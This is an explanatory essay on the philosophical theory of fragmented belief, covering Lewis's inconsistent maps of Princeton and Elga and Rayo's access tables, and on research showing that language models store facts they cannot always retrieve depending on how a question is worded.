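# Fragmented belief and context-dependent access to information in people and language models

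## Having information and being able to use it

Fragmentation of belief is the view, in the philosophy of mind, that a person's beliefs are divided into several bodies of information, or fragments. Each fragment is internally consistent and guides some of the person's behaviour but not all of it. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed versions of this view in the early 1980s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to behave similarly. A model that states a fact in reply to one question may fail to state it in reply to another.

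In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan retells a story that a friend from graduate school told as true. The friend is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house goes out. The friend decides to check email instead, goes upstairs and flips the switch on the computer. Nothing happens, because the computer runs on the same power as the television. The friend may then slap their forehead and look around to see whether anyone noticed.

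The embarrassment suggests that Egan's friend already knew a computer would not work in a power cut. If asked, the friend would have said so and explained why. Egan calls this a failure to bring to bear: the friend had a piece of information and did not use it in a decision to which it was relevant. Someone who had never learned that a power cut affects a whole house at once would also have climbed the stairs, but they would have been puzzled by the dead computer and learned something new, whereas Egan's friend learned nothing about electricity that evening. Both mistakes lead to the same action, but they call for different remedies, since the ignorant person needs teaching and Egan's friend needed only a reminder.

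That none of these things came to mind for a minute does not mean the friend stopped believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that people can believe something without thinking about it, and that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at any moment. If people stopped believing whatever they weren't thinking about, they would believe almost nothing.

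### One map or an atlas

In a paper published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Philosophers have several ways of making this idea precise, and Mandelkern's class handout *Mind & Language* (2026) sets out two. The first represents a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds that the person has not ruled out, where a possible world is a way things might be, with every detail settled. The person believes a proposition if it is true in every world in the set. The second uses credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A credence function assigns a credence to each proposition in line with the laws of probability, and the person believes any proposition whose credence reaches some threshold, usually above 0.5. Beliefs can also be represented by a list of propositions, provided the list is consistent and obeys closure, the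 principle that whoever believes some propositions also believes what follows from them.

In a possible-worlds model, belief is closed under entailment, so a person believes whatever follows from their beliefs. Suppose that the power is out in every world the friend has not ruled out, and that a power cut stops the computer in each of those worlds. Then the computer is dead in all of them, and the model cannot represent the friend as missing that conclusion. A model that uses credences allows slightly less confidence in the conclusion than in the premises, but the difference is too small to explain the mistake. If the friend has a credence of 0.99 in each of the two premises, the laws of probability require at least 0.98 in the conclusion, and someone that sure the computer will not start would not go upstairs to read email on it.

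Egan objects mainly to the unity of these models, and less to closure. Each model describes a person at a given time by one body of belief, which has to explain everything the person does because of their beliefs. Every belief in it is, in his phrase, "always on". No single map can explain both the climb and the correct answer about computers and power cuts, because the climb requires a map on which the computer will probably work and the answer requires one on which it cannot.

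A defender of the single map would have trouble explaining the climb as habit with no belief behind it. Habit is a fair explanation when someone flips a light switch in a dark room during a power cut, but the friend saw that the film was over, thought of another way to spend the evening and made a plan. The defender would also have trouble claiming that the friend's beliefs changed between the climb and the embarrassment, because in unified models beliefs normally change in response to evidence. Asking the friend on the stairs, "Does your computer need electricity?" would have drawn the right answer without supplying any evidence about electricity.

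Keeping the single map but dropping closure doesn't help much either. The map could then show that the power was out and that computers need power, but omit the conclusion. This explains the climb, but not why two beliefs that normally guide the friend so reliably had no effect on the stairs, when a reminder from anyone would have been enough for the friend to use them. Egan concludes that the problem is having a single map, whether or not it is closed.

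In 2018, Seth Yalcin proposed replacing the map with an atlas. A person has many maps and uses different ones on different occasions. The formal change is small, since it only replaces the old model's single set of worlds with a set of such sets, one for each fragment. Each fragment can be consistent and closed under entailment even when the atlas as a whole is neither. In one version of the power cut that Egan describes, the fragment with the information that the television needs power also includes the outage, but the fragment with the information that the computer needs power does not.

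If we model a person's beliefs as the pages of an atlas, we also need to specify which page the person uses in each situation. Otherwise we can't distinguish two people who have the same pages but use them in opposite situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo's access tables specify this by listing the information available to the person in each situation. The atlas comparison is misleading in one respect, because a person can use two pages at once. Stalnaker imagined a shrewd chess player who cannot put his skill into words, and in Egan's version the player plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice. A theorist who was free to add a page for every odd act could "explain" any behaviour, so the pages have to be few and general enough for the theory to make predictions.

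### What a language model stores and what it reads

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training on a vast body of text adjusts these weights until the network predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The weights hold what the model has learned, and there is no separate list of facts where someone could look up the capital of Peru. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts, such as examples of helpful replies. When someone uses the finished model, they give it a text to work on, called a prompt, and the weights don't change.

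A fact can reach a model's answer through the prompt or through the weights. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use the sentence that contains it, however the user phrases the question, because a mechanism called attention lets the model combine each word with information from other relevant words in the text. When the fact is in the weights, the model has no such sentence to draw on. The fact is stored, roughly, as a tendency to produce certain words after certain others, and the question has to trigger that tendency.

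In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, each fact gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and the model had to pick the name that fitted a given description. It was almost always right with all the facts in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the facts alone. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a connected system of knowledge, and it largely closed when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added these to the training texts. On some of the hardest questions, having the facts in the prompt also helped little.

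A language model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when the prompt's wording differs from the wording it was trained on. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on identical sentences about invented countries, of the form "The capital of X is Y". The copies differed only in their earlier training, in which one had seen other facts in five different wordings and the other had seen them only as statements. Both could then complete the trained sentence for more than 99 per cent of the facts tested. Prompted with "- Capital of X:", the first copy gave the right capital 97.7 per cent of the time and the second never did. Training the second copy four times as long did not help. But when the researchers took the internal state that the trained wording produces just before the answer and inserted it while the second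 copy processed the other wording, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 per cent, which shows that the capitals were already stored in its weights.

These models were tiny by current standards. Larger ones store far more, but in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that they too fail to produce much of what they store. The researchers tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Completing the passage is indirect evidence of storage, since a model might sometimes guess, but the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess.

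Fine-tuning can make stored facts harder for a model to retrieve. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning lowered a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy.

In written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps join the text that the model is working on, so they can carry a fact from the weights to where attention can use it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that have no steps to work through. When they copied out the related facts that a model had recalled while reasoning and gave them back to it with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit returned. Some of the benefit did not depend on content, since replacing the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated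 to the same length, still raised accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. However, reasoning that contains invented facts leads more often to a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues estimate that reasoning recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that models do not know without it.

Besides examining what models write, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information off a model's internal activity as it processes a text. In several studies listed in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), probes found the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. Millière and Buckner caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes too, as Jang and colleagues did.

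### Knowledge and fault

The forehead-slap suggests that Egan's friend knew, halfway up the stairs, that the computer would not work, but the climb suggests otherwise. The atlas account of belief leaves this open because it does not specify how many fragments, or which ones, must contain a fact before a person counts as knowing it. One could require only a single fragment, or enough of the behaviour typical of a believer, and the choice matters for models as much as for people. Calderon and colleagues define a fact as encoded but not known if a model supplies it in its original passage but misses it in one of four rewordings. Given the three correct answers, one could also reasonably say that the model knows the fact and sometimes fails to produce it.

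Failing to connect facts cannot always be a fault. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need their beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick, and Egan thinks a person with limited attention does well not to call them up. He had argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that fragmentation can even protect people whose ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, by keeping a bad belief from affecting the rest. When someone fails to call up beliefs they do need, he leaves open whether the failure is one of rationality or of some other kind.

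In the power cut, the lapse only led to an unnecessary walk upstairs. When a similar lapse injures someone, people want to know whether to blame the person who had the facts but did not put them together. Ignorance is often an excuse, but this person cannot claim ignorance in the ordinary sense. Yet when they acted, they were no more aware of their mistake than someone who had never learned the facts.

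## Lewis's two inconsistent maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. Lewis described himself as "the repository of a mildly inconsistent corpus", where a corpus is any body of information, such as a person's beliefs or an encyclopedia.

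Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so they can't be roughly parallel. With a tolerance of 30 degrees, all three beliefs could just about have been true.

Lewis wrote little about how he acted on these beliefs, so Egan invents some behaviour. Egan's Lewis points across the street when asked on Nassau Street which way north is, and along the tracks when asked on the train. Wherever he is, he thinks the street and the railway are parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them.

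In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so someone who believed all the consequences of these three beliefs would also believe that Princeton is in Portugal. Lewis used the example to explain why he didn't believe that.

### Two fragments

Lewis proposes that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once. Egan models this with two sets of possible worlds, omitting "roughly" for simplicity. The street fragment contains only worlds in which Nassau Street and the railway both run east–west, and the railway fragment contains only worlds in which both run north–south. A proposition holds in a fragment if it is true in all of that fragment's worlds.

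| Proposition | Holds in the street fragment | Holds in the railway fragment | Believed if one fragment is enough | Believed only if it holds in every fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs east–west | yes | no | yes | no |
| The railway runs north–south | no | yes | yes | no |
| The street and the railway are parallel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The railway runs east–west | yes | no | yes | no |
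| The street runs east–west and the railway runs north–south | no | no | no | no |

The belief that the street and the railway are parallel holds in both fragments, so it guides Lewis everywhere. Closure holds within each fragment because each is a single set of worlds. On Nassau Street, Lewis believes that the street runs east–west and that the railway is parallel to it, so he can conclude that the railway runs east–west. On the train, he believes that the railway runs north–south. He therefore has two incompatible beliefs about the railway, but he never believes their conjunction.

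Closure fails across fragments. Lewis counted a proposition as one of his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment, which we can call the any-fragment rule. Under this rule, a person believes everything that follows from any single belief, because any fragment that contains the premise also contains the conclusion. But if two premises come from different fragments, the person may not believe even their conjunction.

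Lewis considered two other rules and accepted that both have legitimate uses. The first pools all the fragments and adds everything that follows from them, but then he would have believed that Princeton is in Portugal. Under the second, which counts as beliefs only what holds in every fragment, he would not have believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, even though he would have affirmed it. He was also inclined to think that each fragment is closed under all of classical logic. He admitted that this would need some defending, but his explanation does not depend on it.

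Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in the fifth chapter of *Inquiry* (1984), but he started from the connection between belief and action. He held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A person can have one set of dispositions for some kinds of action and a different set for others, and so be in two belief states at the same time. Someone can therefore believe P in one state and Q in the other without believing both together in either.

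On this account, a person who believes P and believes Q has to combine the two beliefs before they can act on both together. A reminder is enough in the power cut example because the beliefs are compatible, but Lewis's beliefs about Princeton conflicted, so he could not combine them without giving up some of what he believed. He reports that when the fragments came together, his beliefs changed at once, and he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

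### A single inconsistent map

A defender of the unified model might keep one body of belief and allow it to be inconsistent, so that it contains all three beliefs about Princeton. A possible-worlds model would then have to include "impossible worlds", in which some contradictions are true. Lewis and Stalnaker both rejected impossible worlds, but Egan thinks the proposal fails even for theorists who accept them, because it does not fit how Lewis behaves.

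In Egan's story, Lewis points confidently in one direction on the street and just as confidently in another on the train, and in each place he acts like someone with a consistent picture of the town. It is hard to say how someone would act on a single contradictory map. They might choose directions at random or give up on finding their way, but Lewis does neither. Bendaña and Mandelbaum raise a similar problem in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) when they ask how a person would manage to wash if they believed that their bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. Describing Lewis as having one inconsistent set of beliefs captures the conflict between his two pictures of Princeton, but leaves out which one he acts on in each place.

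Some logicians had proposed weakening the logic instead. Relevant logicians hold that the premises of a valid argument must bear on its conclusion, so the direction of a street in Princeton can't be used to prove anything about Portugal. One of them, Nuel Belnap, had discussed how a computer that answers questions from a data bank could keep conflicting entries from spoiling all its answers. But as Lewis pointed out, relevant logic still allows the step from several statements to their conjunction, since the statements are clearly relevant to it. Anyone who combined his three beliefs in this way would come to believe that the town had an impossible layout, which Lewis never believed.

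The defender could add that the inconsistent beliefs sit in one store, but that a person uses only part of it at a time. This would explain the pointing, but a model that allows such partial access is no longer unified. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a person who can open only one of two databases at a time and a person who can reach only half of a single database. Lewis left open whether his beliefs were divided in storage or only in use.

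### Does a divided mind have to be consistent?

Philosophers commonly hold that a rational person's beliefs should be consistent, and Lewis's did not meet that standard. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that the standard does not apply to ordinary people because their beliefs are fragmented. The preface paradox goes back to a 1965 paper by David Makinson. In Lai's version, Anna has written a history book after years of study and believes every claim in it. She also knows that she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim is false. Each belief seems rational, but they cannot all be true.

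Lai argues that the demand for consistency assumes both that a person's beliefs form a unified whole and that the parts of this whole must fit together. He concludes that rationality and consistency do not conflict in Anna's case, whether or not her beliefs are unified. If they are not, the first assumption is false and the demand does not apply to her. If they are, she has the whole book and all her reasons for it in mind at once, so she has no good reason to think it contains a mistake. Lai compares her to someone who writes a book of only two sentences. It would be absurd for a writer who remembered both sentences and the evidence for them to add that one was false.

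Lai concludes that Anna's beliefs are consistent in either case, but this does not follow if they are fragmented. If a demand does not apply to Anna, she cannot be criticised for failing to meet it, but her beliefs may still conflict. Lewis described the disagreements between his fragments as inconsistencies in his beliefs as a whole, and he saw fragmentation as a way to contain them. On his account, Anna's beliefs would be inconsistent without doing her much harm.

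The claim that a unified Anna would have no reason for doubt also faces a problem. Suppose that her book makes 300 claims, that she is 99 per cent sure of each, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. She should therefore be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake, however well she remembers it. With two claims, the chance of a mistake is only about 2 per cent, which explains why the preface would be absurd in a very short book. In reply to a related objection, Lai argues that if we take remote possibilities of error seriously, we can't rationally believe any ordinary fact, such as that there is still furniture in a room we have just left. But a historian can allow a 1 per cent chance of error in each claim without being a sceptic. A single credence function can easily represent Anna's attitude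 to her book, so the preface paradox is weaker evidence for fragmentation than the Princeton case.

### When fragments limit the damage

In *Seeing and believing*, Egan argues that some minds would do better to be fragmented however much processing power they had. If perception or some other mechanism produces beliefs automatically, and some of them are false, keeping those beliefs in a separate fragment limits what the person infers from them and does because of them. Egan therefore thinks it is a mistake to excuse Lewis by pointing to his limited memory and attention, and to assume that with enough processing power he would have combined all his beliefs and been better for it.

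Visual illusions show how this could happen. Quilty-Dunn's *Believing in Perceiving* describes a classical theory on which perceptual experience includes full beliefs about what one perceives. Most philosophers have given up the theory, partly because people who know they are looking at an illusion believe the opposite of what they seem to see. But if beliefs come in fragments, a person could have both beliefs at once. Experiments by Dan Gilbert and colleagues (1993) suggest more generally that people first believe whatever they take in and need effort to reject it afterwards. Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept this view but call it controversial.

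Suppose two carpenters have each measured twenty boards with a good tape measure. Two of the boards are exactly 90 centimetres long, but the grain makes one look longer than the other, and on seeing it each carpenter automatically comes to believe that it is longer. The carpenters differ only in how their beliefs are organised.

The unified carpenter has a single consistent map, so adding the new belief to it means discarding the measurements of those two boards. If the tape gave the wrong lengths for them, it may have given wrong lengths for the other eighteen too. The carpenter therefore trims a board that was already the right length and measures all the others again. More processing power would not help, since it would only let the carpenter draw further conclusions from a false belief.

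The fragmented carpenter keeps the new belief in a fragment that guides quick choices, such as which board to pick up when someone asks for the longer one. The measurements stay in another fragment, which guides the cutting. This carpenter may hand over the wrong board but doesn't spoil any wood.

If the tape were faulty and the first impression correct, the fragmented carpenter would keep cutting boards to the wrong length, while the unified carpenter would notice the problem. A third carpenter, with a single map and the ability to reject the illusion immediately, would do better than both when the tape was good. Egan's argument is about people who lack that ability. It shows that fragmentation can be the best option available to someone who forms beliefs unreliably, but not that it would be best for everyone.

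In his later chapter, Egan compares two people who both have strong evidence for some proposition. One has unified beliefs and thinks the proposition is false. The other has fragmented beliefs, and believes the proposition in one fragment but is undecided in another. The person with fragmented beliefs responds better to the evidence. Egan also considers a student whose philosophy class has convinced them that causation doesn't exist. Nobody could play billiards while relying on that belief, so it may be rational for the student to use it in seminar arguments and ignore it when playing billiards.

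Keeping two separate maps of Princeton still wasn't useful to Lewis. Both were wrong about which way north was, and he didn't notice the errors because he kept the maps separate.

### Models and memory

Two sets of worlds can describe Lewis's behaviour well even if nothing in his head is divided in two, and many philosophers claim no more than this when they talk about fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the stronger claim that fragments are real structures in which memory stores information, and that a person can access each of them separately. They contrast this with a single web of belief, an idea usually traced to the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which every belief connects with every other and a change to one can affect them all.

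On their theory, a person usually updates one fragment at a time. A contradiction within a fragment is uncomfortable and prompts the person to resolve it, perhaps by giving up one of the conflicting beliefs or moving it to another fragment. A contradiction between two fragments need not have this effect. A division like Lewis's can therefore result from a contradiction as well as help a person tolerate one.

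The theory also allows a person to store several copies of the same belief, and the more copies there are, the harder the belief is to give up. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people cling to the belief that they are good or clever because they store it in many fragments. If beliefs instead formed a web, the hardest to revise should be those of logic and arithmetic, since changing them would require the most changes elsewhere.

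In a model made of sets of worlds, the belief that Nassau Street and the railway are parallel is true in every world of both sets. For Bendaña and Mandelbaum, Lewis would instead have two copies of that belief, but only one copy each of his beliefs about the direction of the street and the direction of the railway. They would therefore expect the belief that the two are parallel to be the last he gave up. When Lewis corrected himself, he did keep it and give up the other two, but he may have done so because he looked at a real map.

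They also propose rules for how fragments form and which of them a person uses. A person in new surroundings opens a new fragment, with their idea of the place as its heading. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert stores it under the heading of the café, and will recall it faster when something brings the café to mind. If the information matters enough to them, they may copy it to a fragment with its own heading, so that they can find it when they are elsewhere. A person searches the fragment already in use first, then one whose heading matches the topic, then one headed by something else they have noticed, and finally the largest. These rules suggest that Lewis opened one fragment when he first walked down Nassau Street and another when he first took the train.

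Bendaña and Mandelbaum support the general theory with experiments on memory and reasoning, but they present the rules about headings as a hypothesis. Egan suspects their account can't explain Stalnaker's chess player. If the surroundings determine which fragment is open, the same fragment should guide both his expert play and his terrible advice.

If fragments are real structures, the theory can at least be shown to be wrong. According to the abstract of *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same volume as Bendaña and Mandelbaum's, fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Philosophers who use fragments only to describe behaviour risk explaining very little, whereas claims about headings and copies could turn out to be false.

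## Recalling a fact from one question but not from another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) imagine Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it and can't produce it. Elga and Rayo use the example to show that a list of the information someone has is not enough to explain what they do. Jack's beliefs about his neighbour are consistent, unlike Lewis's two conflicting maps of Princeton, yet he can use what he knows to deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but not to greet her by name through her door. Language models also sometimes recall a fact in only one direction.

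Jack's memory is like a phone book that lists his neighbours only by name. An ordinary phone book contains the same listings as a "reverse" phone book, which lists entries by number, but finding the name that goes with a number means reading through hundreds of pages. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books because they could look up the name of the person at a particular number, then call and use the name to win the person's trust and trick them into giving away information. Elga and Rayo call information accessible for a purpose if it is immediately available for that purpose.

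Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". The answer is "dreamt", which most English speakers can spell. If told beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they could fairly have replied that they already knew that, so it is odd that the puzzle takes any thought. Elga and Rayo propose that the solver had the information all along, and that solving the puzzle makes it accessible for a new purpose. Some philosophers would say the solver also learns something new, but Elga and Rayo doubt it.

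### Access tables

An access table lists situations that call for a choice, called elicitation conditions, and the information the person can access in each one. A shortened table for Jack has two rows.

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the flat | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him a flat and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

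To predict what Jack will do, we also need to know what he wants. He should act to satisfy his desires, given the information he can access in his present situation. Suppose he finds a letter for Beatrice Ogden in his own letterbox. The first row of the table applies, so if he wants her to have it, he will take it to 23-H. If he would rather avoid her, he will use the same information to stay away from 23-H. Now suppose he is standing outside 23-H without a letter and wants to greet his neighbour by name. The second row applies, so we predict that he will hesitate or settle for a plain hello.

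Elga and Rayo use "information" for false information too, so Lewis's mistakes about Princeton could also appear in a table. The information also doesn't have to be written down somewhere in the person's head. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, who pointed out that someone ordering a book may care only that it arrives quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or was printed that morning.

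### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose Jack sits two short exams. In one he must complete the sentence "The person in flat ___ is named Beatrice Ogden", and in the other "The person in flat 23-H is named ___". He passes the first and fails the second. A theorist who describes Jack simply by what he believes has to decide whether he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden. Neither answer fits his results, because he should pass both exams if he believes it and fail both if he doesn't.

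Degrees of confidence don't explain Jack's answers, because both exams concern the same proposition. If his credence in it were high, we would expect him to answer both questions correctly, and if it were low, neither. If it were in the middle, we would expect him to hesitate over both, but he answers one instantly and the other not at all.

The theorist might reply that Jack has no belief about the matter until hearing his neighbour's name in the question gives him one. Elga and Rayo then ask what about Jack beforehand made him answer so quickly. If the theorist says it was nothing in his mental state, the theorist's account of that state leaves out his memories. If the theorist says Jack had a memory that became a belief when he recalled it, we still need to know which memories he can recall in response to which questions. An access table contains this information. Elga and Rayo call this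 kind of relativity "indexing", and they can't see how any theory could explain Jack without some form of it.

Calling a person confused is also too vague. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups. When the same witness works with a sketch artist, the sketch shows a fat face with no beard, and the witness is just as confident. A second witness has the opposite pattern, picking beardless men from line-ups but helping produce sketches of bearded ones. Both are confused about the beard, and both could be said to believe that the criminal had one and that he didn't. Because these descriptions fit both witnesses, they couldn't help a detective predict which man each would pick. A table could, because it lists which face guides each witness's line-up choices and which guides the sketch.

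### Two rows at once

Jack answers one question at a time, but two rows can apply at once to Stalnaker's chess player, who plays well and advises badly: one for choosing moves and one for explaining them. For example, he might move his knight to the right square while telling a classmate that it belongs somewhere else.

To turn right, a cyclist usually has to begin by steering left. Competent cyclists do this all the time, but Elga and Rayo note that most of them describe the opposite when they explain how to turn. A more striking case is D.F., a patient whose brain damage had left her unable to recognise shapes. She could neither describe nor demonstrate the angle of a slot, but she could use that angle to post a card through the slot without error.

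D.F.'s case shows a difference between access tables and the model of Seth Yalcin, who proposed the atlas. In Yalcin's model, as Elga and Rayo describe it, belief is relative to a question, and a question divides all the possible worlds into groups, one for each possible answer. The question of who lives in 23-H groups worlds by the occupant of that flat, while the question of where Beatrice Ogden lives groups them by her address. Jack could therefore believe that she lives in 23-H relative to the second question but not the first. This model gives more information than a table does about how two conditions differ, because the two questions divide the possibilities differently. But D.F. faces the same question, what angle the slot is at, whether she is describing the slot or posting a card through it. A model that uses only questions would need something extra to distinguish the two tasks.

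### Decisions and trains of thought

Elga and Rayo developed access tables into a theory of decision in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021). In their opening example, Moriarty gives Watson a logic problem that takes experts hours to solve. He will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. With seconds to go, Watson hears that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is surely reasonable for Watson to look at the note.

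Standard decision theory can't explain why. In that theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The laws of probability give every logical truth a credence of 1, so Watson already counts as certain of the answer, and looking at the note would take a little effort for no gain. This is one form of the problem of logical omniscience, which is that standard models of belief treat ordinary people as if they knew every logical truth.

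If we let Watson's credences break the laws of probability, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. To rule this out, we might require that when one sentence obviously entails another, a competent reasoner should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. But suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on to Z. If credence never falls at any step, then the credence in Z is at least as high as the credence in A, even if it is very hard to see that A entails Z. A single credence function that respects every obvious entailment must therefore also respect many that are far from obvious.

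Elga and Rayo's solution is to give Watson many credence functions, one for each choice condition (their term here for an elicitation condition). Each function obeys the laws of probability. A person should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the function for their present condition. For someone whose table has only one row, this is the standard rule.

A competent person's credences need to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" only for the sentences the person is attending to, not for every sentence in the language. The steps from A to Z can then be spread over many rows, so that each step is accessible in some condition but no condition makes them all accessible. Elga and Rayo apply this to the logician Gottlob Frege, who learned from Bertrand Russell in 1902 that his mathematical system contained a contradiction. On their account, Frege had understood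 his system perfectly well, but the step that led to the contradiction was accessible to him only when he attended to the particular case Russell had found.

To model a train of thought, Elga and Rayo have Moriarty's associate offer Watson a bet on a complicated sentence. The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

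Watson can't tell at a glance whether this could be true, so he works through it in parts. The first part, "(S and not W) or S", is true exactly when it is sunny. The last part, "(S and W) or W", is true exactly when it is windy. The middle part is true exactly when it is not both sunny and windy, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. In each step of the model, Watson attends to a few sentences and then adds what he has noticed about them to every row of his table. By the end, every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet.

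The same rule covers choices about what to attend to. Suppose Watson starts out 10 per cent confident that the sentence is true. Buying the bet at once has an expected value of £5, since a one-in-ten chance of £100 is worth £10 and the bet costs £5. Suppose also that he expects a minute's thought to settle the matter, and would pay £1 to avoid the effort. If he thinks first, he will buy the bet only if the sentence turns out to be true, which gives him a one-in-ten chance of gaining £95. That is worth £9.50, or £8.50 after subtracting £1 for the effort, so he should think. By the same reasoning, he should attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't yet examined rather than to one he has just checked or to a happy childhood memory. Elga and Rayo admit that this threatens a regress, because working out whether to think also takes thought.

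Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, objects that it is too much to ask Watson to add each new insight to every row, since he needs the conclusion only in the row he is using to turn down the bet. Egan also thinks that the decision rule overlooks one kind of mistake. Suppose Egan has promised to collect his children from school, but the promise has slipped his mind and he is at his desk writing comments on a paper. Given the information he is using, carrying on writing may well have the highest expected utility, but he ought to be using the information about the children. His friend's trip upstairs in the power cut also counts as a good choice under the rule. The rule is a test of how well people choose given the information they have called up, which may be the wrong information.

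### Can an access table fit anything?

Egan also worries that some pairing of situations with information will match whatever a person does. If each row can have its own desires as well as its own credences, as Elga and Rayo suggest, there will be even more pairings to choose from. A table might then merely restate, in a complicated way, the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that theories of fragmented belief make a circular prediction. They predict that people will act on a belief when its fragment is active, but give no account of what makes a fragment active except that it is guiding what the person does. The prediction therefore amounts to saying that people will act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it.

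Psychologists have found that whether people retrieve a memory depends on how recently and how often they have retrieved it before, and on whether something around them acts as a cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". A theorist could build these findings into the prediction, but Norby thinks the fragments would then add nothing to it. He also doubts that fragments match the divisions psychologists have found in memory. Facts about animals seem to belong to a single memory system, yet a picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders.

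The theorist could weaken the claim and say that people act on their beliefs only in some circumstances, but Norby replies that this is true of other attitudes too. Suppose someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may still talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. The listener is then acting on the claim in that conversation without believing it.

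The listener in this last example believes that the tooth isn't gold and wants the conversation to go smoothly. Together, that belief and desire explain the whole performance, so we don't need a fragment in which the tooth is gold. In a 2004 blog post, *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposed a test that gives the same result. Fragments are justified only if the best explanation of some of a person's actions is that they take something to be true, the best explanation of others is that they don't, and the difference isn't due to a change of mind. A simpler explanation is usually better. For example, if someone claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first suspect that they mean something unusual by "vegetarian".

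Elga and Rayo answer the broader charge by limiting how finely a table may divide up situations. The conditions must be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to give a reasonably systematic description. They don't require the rows to match parts of the mind or brain. They compare this with ordinary decision theory, where we assign people credences without saying how the brain stores them. This lets us say that two creatures with very different brains have the same information.

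This limit rules out some tables. Jack's second row covers every occasion on which someone gives him a flat and asks for a name, so it predicts that he will fail with a postman, a police officer or a new tenant, even if we have only seen him fail with a friend. If he gave the police officer the right name straight away, the table would be wrong. We could add a special row for police officers, but after a few such additions the table would no longer be systematic. Jack's next answer can show that a table is wrong even if it fits everything he has done so far, so the table does more than restate his past behaviour.

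The reply is weaker in two other respects. Elga and Rayo don't say how to weigh detail against simplicity, so two theorists could draw up different tables for the same person and both claim a good balance. Elga and Rayo mention one view on which a single table is correct and another on which theorists should use whichever table proves most fruitful, but don't choose between them. The table also can't explain why Jack's memory works from names to flats but not the other way round. Norby is right that the explanation would have to come from research on memory. The table is still useful, though, because we can use research on cues to predict when the name will come to Jack, but to predict where he will take the letter we also need to know what he wants and what information he is acting on.

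### Logical and mathematical ignorance

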